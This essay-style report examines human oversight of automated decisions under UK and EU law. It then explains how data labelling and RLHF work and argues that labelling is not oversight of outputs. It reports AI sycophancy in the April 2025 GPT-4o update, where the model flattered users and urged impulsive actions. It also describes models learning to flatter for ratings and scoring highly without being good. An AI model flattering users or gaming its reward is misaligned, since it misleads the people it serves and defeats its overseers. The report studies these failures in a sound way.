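The report also applies the point about designers to people who know a good deal about the decision. Hiring managers and psychologists help design and configure the models that generate the fit scores, but the ICO says that this alone does not make them meaningfully involved in the resulting scores or recommendations. If configuring a model for a particular employer does not make a psychologist meaningfully involved, it is difficult to see how ranking sample answers once could make a member of the public meaningfully involved.

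The findings do not show how common rubber-stamping is, because the employers were volunteers and the ICO describes what it "frequently" saw without giving a count. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals, in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

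### The EU rule, and a score that counted as a decision

EU law is less permissive than UK law. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that an organisation needs one of three grounds to make such a decision: a contract, a legal provision or the person's consent. The UK now also allows an organisation to rely on its legitimate interests if it has the required safeguards in place.

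Article 22 does not define human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, addressed this in guidelines that it revised in February 2018 and the Board later endorsed. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO, then a member of the Working Party, has kept the substance of these requirements in its own criteria.

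The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft called for assessors who have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and who use that authority when the case warrants it.

The Court of Justice of the EU approached the problem differently in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked the agency to explain and delete its data about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the detailed weightings. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

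The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

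An organisation therefore cannot assume that having a person sign off takes a process outside Article 22. Suppose a German benefits office buys a model that writes an assessment of each claimant, and its officers almost always follow the assessment. Under SCHUFA, the supplier's assessment might itself count as the decision. But the Court was ruling on the status of a score, and it did not say how much a bank employee must do to be meaningfully involved, or how heavily someone must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

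Article 22 may also change. PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn the individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

### Uber's drivers and their ratings

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board, the EU regulators' joint body, summarised the authority's reasons that October in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, deactivation became permanent. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that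 Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also said that Uber had since stopped the violations.

The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, so the French regulator, CNIL, worked on it with the Dutch one. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The finding covers deactivations for low ratings and for suspected fraud. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

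The software acted on ratings that thousands of passengers had given the drivers. The regulator found no human intervention in the deactivations that followed low ratings, so it evidently did not treat the ratings themselves as intervention. Neither the French announcement nor the Board's summary discusses whether a rating could ever count, and neither suggests that Uber argued that it did. The case is therefore not a ruling on ratings, and it does not address people who label training data. The ICO's position on people who only enter data is more relevant, because a passenger who gives two stars supplies a fact about one journey and does not decide whether the driver keeps his account.

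Uber disputes some of the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that its policies included human reviews, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October that there was no final court decision.

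### Oversight and labelling in the AI Act

The GDPR applies to decisions about people. The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems, and its duties on human oversight cover only those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main provision. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

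- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Article 14 is less strict about timing than the ICO. A person who can reverse an output may do so after it has taken effect, and people on the loop and in the loop can both use a stop button. The article requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

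A system that can be overseen is of little use unless someone suitable oversees it, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that they have complied. Such a chart may name the person responsible without showing that they understand the system or have time to question it.

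Legal scholars have also criticised how the Act divides this work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can put a warning about over-reliance on the benefits officer's screen, but it does not control her daily target, which the council sets.

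Labelling and human oversight appear in different articles. The European Commission's *Article 10* lists annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating and aggregation among the operations that prepare data for training, validation and testing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage all of these as part of data governance. This separation is the clearest sign in either body of law that legislators regard labelling and oversight as different jobs.

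The wording of Article 14 supports this reading. It directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include the data-governance duties of Article 10. On that wording, even if a provider employed excellent labellers and documented their work fully, the Act still calls for someone to watch for the remaining risks, so complying with Article 10 does not amount to complying with Article 14. The Act does not, however, forbid the same person from labelling data and overseeing the system at different times.

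### Which generative uses the Act covers, and when

IAPP explains that, for most purposes, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for and how the organisation actually uses it. Using a generative model does not make it high-risk. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions is classified differently from one that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, even if the same language model runs both. The high-risk rules would probably cover a benefits office in an EU country that used a model to decide whether to reduce people's benefits, but Article 14 would not require human oversight of a marketing department's use of the same model to draft slogans.

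None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed duties that would have applied from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 kept their original date. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes the one extension to that date, which is for older systems.

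| AI Act provision | What it governs | Generative uses covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Data governance, including labelling | High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of systems in use | The same high-risk uses | The same dates |
| Article 50(2) | Marking of synthetic content by providers | Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before then |
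| Article 50(4) | Disclosure by deployers | Deepfakes, and published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50(4) is the only rule in the table that already gives legal weight to human review of generated text. A newspaper that uses a model to write a report on a council's budget must disclose that the text was artificially generated, unless it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

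The review must cover the text that the newspaper publishes. People who ranked sample articles while the provider was tuning the model have not reviewed the budget report, so their work cannot qualify the newspaper for the exception. Someone identifiable must also be responsible for the publication, a requirement that goes further than the ICO's criteria.

In other respects the exception requires less than the high-risk rules. Article 50(4) does not specify what training the reviewer needs or how closely they must check the figures, and an editor who reads quickly could miss a wrong budget total and still publish the report without a disclosure. The exception also covers only text. If the newspaper illustrates its report with a generated video of the council leader that viewers could mistake for real, it must disclose that the video is generated, however carefully an editor has checked it.

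## What do people who label training data do, and what does their work change?

The AI Act lists labelling among the operations that prepare data for training, but it doesn't describe the work. Labellers mostly do short tasks on a screen. They might draw a box round each pedestrian in a street photograph, or tag the clothing in a picture and have to decide whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. For a language model, they might write the reply that a good assistant would send to a tenant in arrears, rank several of the model's replies, or mark the violent or sexual passages in a batch.

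Each label is a small record. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a preference example consists of a request, two answers, a mark for the better one, and a person's explanation of the choice in a sentence or two. OpenAI asked its labellers for more when it evaluated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it denigrated a protected group (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Earlier in the project, they also had to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

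### Who does the labelling

Paid crowd workers do much of the routine labelling. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge into Kenyans who worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The workers picked out pedestrians in videos and sorted dialogue into categories. Some did not know what the labels were for, because the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Kenyan labellers earned as little as $2 an hour, while Americans might get $10 to $25 for the same type of work.

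Crowd workers also label violent and sexually abusive material. In May 2024, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden about their working conditions. Their jobs included labelling images and text for systems like ChatGPT, and they described watching murders and sexual abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. A developer can use labels on this kind of material to train a filter that recognises it.

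Specialist contractors earn more and usually write more. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a former journalist it calls Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers checked the result. Managers called the developer only "the client" and halted the project two days after Katya started.

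Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour. But not all of Mercor's work needs a specialist. Katya's next project was to rate real users' conversations with a chatbot, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was suitable.

More than 13,000 volunteers labelled training data for OpenAssistant by writing and rating messages. The project published the collection in 2023 so that anyone could train a chat model on it.

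Other people label data without knowing it. The reCAPTCHA system showed people words from scanned books that text-recognition software could not read, and they had to type the words to get into a website. They thought they were proving they were human, but they were also labelling each image with the correct text. Chatbot users may also not know what happens to their ratings. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) mentions the thumbs up or down that users give to a language model's text as a typical form of feedback.

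### From rankings to a score

RLHF turns labellers' choices into a score and then tunes the language model towards high scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) covers the many variants developers have tried. InstructGPT is old, but its developers documented each step in unusual detail.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate those answers.

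OpenAI then sampled several answers to the same request from a language model, which can answer differently each time because it chooses each fragment of text partly at random. A labeller ranked between four and nine of these answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The scores have to reproduce the labellers' choices as well as possible. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the reward model's probability that a labeller prefers A is

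P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, often written σ(s_A − s_B). Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and OpenAI shifted them so that the example answers the labellers wrote scored zero on average.

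To fit the reward model, the training program computes a loss for each comparison:

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer has a much higher score, and large when the reward model gives the other answer the higher score. The program adjusts the network's values to reduce the average loss.

### Three votes against two

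For example, five labellers might compare two replies to the tenant in arrears. Reply A is warm and explains where to get help, while reply B states the debt and the deadline in two lines. Three labellers prefer A and two prefer B. If d is A's score minus B's, the total loss over the five votes is −3 ln σ(d) − 2 ln σ(−d).

With no gap, the total is 3.47. With a gap of 2 it is 4.63, because the two labellers who chose B now count heavily against such a confident score. The minimum, 3.37, lies where the predicted probability equals the share of votes, so σ(d) = 0.6 and

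d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If one of the three changes their mind, A has two votes out of five and the best gap becomes ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, which reverses the order of the two replies.

If all five had preferred A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so there would be no best value. The same is true of a pair judged by only one person, and Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were like this because extra labels cost money. The reward model still gives moderate scores because the same adjustable values have to fit every comparison, so it can't set each pair's gap separately, and because developers usually stop after one pass through the data.

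A single vote has little effect in a real dataset. Suppose 50,000 comparisons all put a warm reply against a blunt one, and the reward model can give only one score for warmth. If 30,000 labellers prefer the warm reply, the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(30,000 / 20,000), or 0.40547. If one of those labellers switches preference, the gap falls to 0.40538, and the predicted share of people who prefer warmth falls from 60 per cent to 59.998 per cent.

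OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,207 prompts (requests) and averaged the loss over all the pairs of answers from each prompt. A single pair therefore accounted for between about 1 part in 199,000 and 1 part in 1.2 million of the total loss, depending on how many answers the labeller had ranked.

A labeller's whole output has more influence than a single label. If 40 people divided the prompts evenly, each would handle about 830, or 2.5 per cent of the data. If only one person ranked answers about housing benefit, that person's habits could affect the scores for such answers much more than the average suggests. Whoever writes the instructions can influence every comparison. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model was partly aligned to their own preferences.

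### Tuning the language model

In the last step, the language model answers a fresh request, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a request x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is roughly

score(x, y) − β × ln(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here p_old is the probability that the language model would have given this answer before the step began, and p_new is the probability now. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times β, a number the developer chooses. Developers need the penalty because the score only approximates what labellers would think, and with enough tuning a model can produce answers that score highly without being good. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary text from the initial training so that the model would not get worse at other tasks.

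| Step in training InstructGPT | Training prompts | What labellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating model answers | 12,725 | Wrote the answers and most of the prompts |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine answers per prompt |
| Tuning against the reward model | 31,144 | No labelling: the reward model scored the answers |

The prompts in the last row all came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's online test page. OpenAI repeatedly notified them there that it might train on what they typed. A network scored the model's answers to these prompts by generalising from other people's rankings.

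Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes both DPO and RLHF as standard tools. With either method, a labeller's choice affects later answers only through changes to a network's parameters.

### What the labels changed

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion adjustable values to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but their answers would still need checking.

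The effects extended well beyond the labelled examples. About 96 per cent of the data was in English, but the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. The researchers saw this in selected examples and did not measure it systematically. They did test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the new group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups it had learned from.

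Labels can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher in general. The finished model also tended to answer as if false premises were true, probably because few training prompts contained any.

According to Lambert, RLHF mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify. He compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only initial training, names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated facts and dates. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been tuned, names him, gives his dates in office and stops. RLHF explains only part of the difference, because Tülu 3 also went through other kinds of tuning.

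Some labels change nothing. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Even a smaller contract can be worth about $500,000. The developer expects to discard much of the early work while the two sides sort out the instructions. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a finished model.

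### Letting the model choose the examples

Labels cost money, so developers prefer not to pay for ones that barely improve the model. In active learning, the developer trains the model on a small labelled set and runs it on a large unlabelled pool. People then label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, and the developer trains the model again.

A scam filter might give one message a 99 per cent chance of being a scam, another 3 per cent and a third 52 per cent. A label for the first message will almost certainly confirm the filter's prediction, so it adds little information. If the filter's probabilities are right, that label provides about 0.08 bits on average, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. A label for the 3 per cent message provides about 0.19 bits, and one for the 52 per cent message provides almost a full bit, so a person labels the 52 per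 cent message first.

Natarajan and colleagues call people in this arrangement "oracles" because the system chooses the questions and people answer them. They stress that the AI stays in control, and they object to the method's assumption that people want to act as efficient labelling machines. IEEE's entry also uses the word "oracle" and describes the aim as getting more improvement from each label.

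Active learning is a way of choosing which examples to label. The labeller does the same task on harder messages, and each label takes effect when the developer next trains the filter. The program picks a message because its label would be informative, and the message may be an old one that has already caused harm. This selection also makes the labels a poor guide to the filter's overall accuracy. If the filter is wrong about half the messages it was least sure of, it may still be right about nearly all the others.

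### How developers check the labels

The simplest check is redundancy, or giving the same item to several people and taking the majority answer. If each labeller is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. IEEE notes that crowd platforms combine redundancy with agreement statistics to estimate label quality, while expert labelling of medical images or legal text is more accurate but costs more.

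The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so statisticians often subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If each choice is treated as an even one between two answers, 72.6 per cent becomes (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers shared some standards but disagreed about many answers.

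Developers can also test labellers on items whose answers they already know. reCAPTCHA paired the unreadable word with one it could check. OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them by comparing their rankings and their judgements of sensitive text with those of its researchers. It looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement on each. It also looked for candidates whose sample answers the researchers rated at least 6 out of 7.

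These checks are good at catching carelessness and misunderstood instructions. Employers add surveillance to catch cheating. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

None of this shows that a label is right. If five labellers who haven't seen the claim file all prefer a clear, confident letter that treats one month's overtime as a permanent pay rise, they agree perfectly, but the benefit figure is still wrong. Having several people label the same item helps only if they make different mistakes. Lambert lists several biases that labellers tend to share, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user's beliefs. Labellers with the same bias agree more often, so shared bias can make the agreement statistics look better.

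Test items have a similar limit, because the answer key contains the developer's opinions. A labeller who agrees with OpenAI's researchers has shown that she can apply their standard, but not that it is a good standard for a tenant's letter. A majority vote can also hide real disagreement among labellers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when text particularly affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to labellers from that group instead of following the average.

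Label checks also assess only the data, not the model trained on it. Lambert observes that outsiders can't tell whether a finished model follows the intent of its labelling instructions, since companies keep the process closed. A developer could find out by testing the model, but not from a high agreement score among labellers.

### Experts and AI feedback

Developers now depend much less on ordinary people's preferences than they did in 2022, partly because other models can do much of the work of writing and comparing answers. Lambert writes that only people could provide good enough answers and reliable comparisons until models reached about GPT-4's standard. AI-generated example answers have largely replaced human-written ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For comparisons, academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well as human ones, but leading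 laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

For some tasks, a program can check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, and a developer can use the result as the reward without needing anyone's opinion. Lambert describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest main type of tuning. 科技迷M explains that this method led to the demand for experts. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, while models that could test their own code kept improving. A financial analysis can't be tested by running it, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work consists of.

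The result is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. An experienced officer might require the benefits letter to state the new weekly amount, give the deadline for a challenge and treat one month's overtime as temporary. A grading model can check each answer against the list, and the developer can use the total score as the reward. *JudgmentBench* names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks without an automatic check.

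AI systems write rubrics too. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* used Claude Opus 4.8 to write a rubric for every example in a set of human preferences. The rubrics averaged 2,062 characters, almost eight times as long as the reasons people had given. *JudgmentBench* notes that much recent work assumes rubrics generated from reference answers are roughly as informative as those experts write. For the benefits letter, that assumption would depend on whether the reference answer had handled the overtime correctly.

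People still supply many of the prompts, the hardest problems and the correct answers developers use to test their models. Workers' conditions have not necessarily improved as their qualifications have risen. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert it calls Victoria, who took on work for a leading AI laboratory through a digital talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over, while the number of people competing for the tasks tripled.

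## Why is labelling by the general public not oversight of outputs?

However carefully labellers work, they judge examples. The letter a claimant later receives is a different text, which the model writes after the labellers have finished. This gap is the main reason for not counting labelling as oversight, and it exists whoever the labellers are. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person oversees an output only if they pass all five tests: sight, timing, power, competence and charge.
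2. A labeller judges an example, and the developer uses that judgement to adjust a model.
3. The adjusted model then produces new outputs. The labeller, as a labeller, cannot see them, act on them before they take effect or stop them.
4. Labelling is therefore not oversight of those outputs, whoever does it.
5. Labellers from the general public usually lack the competence and the charge as well.

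The fourth step is the conclusion. The fifth strengthens the argument when the labellers are members of the public, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The words "as a labeller" matter because the same person might review letters on another day.

### One labeller and one letter

Suppose that in March a retired teacher ranks sample letters about housing benefit for the company that develops the council's model. In June, the model drafts a letter that treats one month's overtime as a permanent pay rise.

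The teacher fails the test of sight because she saw the samples but not the June letter or the claim file. Even if some of the samples contained the same mistake, nobody can tell that this letter is wrong without comparing its figure with the claimant's payslips.

The test requires a chance to act on the output, but she gave her rankings in March, when the letter sent in June did not yet exist. She also had no power over the letter. Her rankings slightly changed the scores that the developer used in training, but they could not stop a particular letter from being sent. If she heard about the mistake in June, she could telephone the council, as anyone could.

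A benefits specialist in the labeller's place would fail these three tests too. Competence and charge depend more on who the labeller is. She can probably tell which letter is clearer and kinder, but she is unlikely to know how the rules treat overtime. A former benefits officer doing the same work would know, which is why the fifth step includes the word "usually". She has charge of the rankings, because the labelling company assigned them to her and may refuse to pay for careless ones, but she doesn't answer to the council for its letters. Someone who solved a reCAPTCHA puzzle hadn't even agreed to label anything.

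Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ in that the rater has seen a real output. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a "Love" reaction. Each training example contains up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest request, the answer, and a 1 or 0 for whether the answer received the reaction. These users meet the requirement of seeing the output they judge. They may also be unusually competent to judge it, since a tenant knows better than any contractor whether her overtime was a one-off. But she already has the answer when she rates it, so her rating can't stop it. She is in the same position as the teacher with respect to the answers the model later gives other people.

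### Expert labellers and lay overseers

Expert labelling is therefore not oversight of outputs either. A housing lawyer who ranked the teacher's samples would know the overtime rule, and her rankings might well produce a better model, but she still wouldn't have seen the June letter. A council that pays extra for a model tuned by lawyers still needs someone to check its letters.

Baum and Laux make the same distinction between an annotator who answers a system's queries in active learning and a manager who can, at least in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Researchers describe both as "in the loop", but Baum and Laux distinguish them by each person's causal influence on the decision, so the annotator's qualifications make no difference.

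A member of the public could therefore be an overseer. If the council recruited the retired teacher, taught her the benefit rules, showed her each letter with its claim file, let her hold back bad letters and made this her job, she would pass all five tests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* observes that the role usually goes to experts in the subject or to "oversight experts", whom organisations train to detect AI failures. The second group suggests that people can learn much of what the role requires through training, even if their previous career did not teach it.

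### Researchers who call training feedback "oversight"

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, might object that their field has called this kind of work oversight for years. Christiano and colleagues used the term "human overseer" in 2017 for someone comparing video clips, and the usage has spread since. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of "scalable oversight". One, from a 2016 paper, is the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. The broader one, from a 2022 paper, is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

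*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is a current example. In its experiments, a strong model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its solution. A critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five model pairings tested, where the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues care about these mistakes because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

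The paper calls this a protocol for scalable oversight, but the judges were language models, so no human was in the loop. The judge's verdict is meant to serve as a reward label, so the protocol oversees the training signal and, through it, how the model will generally behave. That oversight is sensible, but a council can't infer from it that anyone will read the letters the model writes for it.

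Some alignment research comes closer to the oversight of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "amplified oversight", in which a person gives feedback on a single request and the AI's answer to it. The aim is feedback as good as the person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, reports a study of people who checked whether an AI's factual claims were true. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

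Such a fact-checker oversees the answer if a "false" verdict keeps it from reaching the user. If the verdict only goes into a dataset, the fact-checker has labelled an example, even though the work can involve the same screen, skill and care.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that much of the work on scalable oversight uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas the overseer of a deployed model is often a person deciding whether to accept one answer. In the paper's example, a conference organiser tests a model's claim that a schedule has no clashes by picking one of the schedule's requirements at random and checking it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a single check finds the problem 5 per cent of the time, and ten independent random checks find it about 40 per cent of the time. Ranking other schedules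 for training data might make the model less likely to produce a clash, but it can't show whether this schedule has one.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses "supervision" in another sense. The system divides a complex task into small parts, and a user without expertise chooses between options or ranks them instead of writing detailed requirements. These choices are about her own task, so they directly affect what she gets, unlike training labels. But they only describe what she wants, and somebody still has to check the result.

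### Influence over every output

A labelling company could argue that its labellers matter more than the officer who reads the council's letters, even though the labellers never see those letters. Labels affect everything the model later writes, while the officer affects only the letters she has time to read.

Better labelling can prevent far more errors than checking outputs. Suppose a model gets the benefit figure wrong in 1,000 of every 10,000 letters, and better labels reduce this to 600. An officer who reads 500 of those 10,000 letters before they go out will come across about 30 of the remaining errors. Even if she catches them all, she will have prevented 30 errors, compared with 400 for the labels. A council that could afford only one of the two might reasonably choose the labels.

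But the labels can't do anything more for the 600 claimants whose letters are still wrong. Only someone who can check those letters and stop them from being sent can help. Similarly, a driving instructor affects every journey a former pupil makes, probably more than any passenger will, but can't brake during any of them.

Labellers are also many separate people, not the single person assumed in the objection. A labeller who changes one vote among 50,000 barely changes the score, and cannot decide how others vote or how the developer uses the result. The developer chooses which signals to train on and how much weight to give each one, so if anyone controls the model through its labels, the developer does.

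### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs ratings had a large and unwelcome influence on an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, which means that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest answers. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

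The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI judged that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also judged that the ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

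*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots in commercial use, describes why user ratings can mislead. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to earn ratings could learn to flatter. They often left a clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so a model could also learn to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped training directly on predicted ratings and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

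Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, it had several chances to notice that the model was sycophantic. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

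OpenAI monitored use of the new version and feedback from users for two days after the release. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore used user feedback to train the model, to justify launching it and, along with other signals, to monitor it afterwards. Each time, OpenAI's staff decided what to do about the feedback. A user who disliked the flattery could click thumbs-down on every answer, but the update remained in place until the company withdrew it. The expert testers were closer to being overseers, since judging the model was their job and they saw its behaviour before release. They could object to the launch but couldn't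 block it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when user tests look good.

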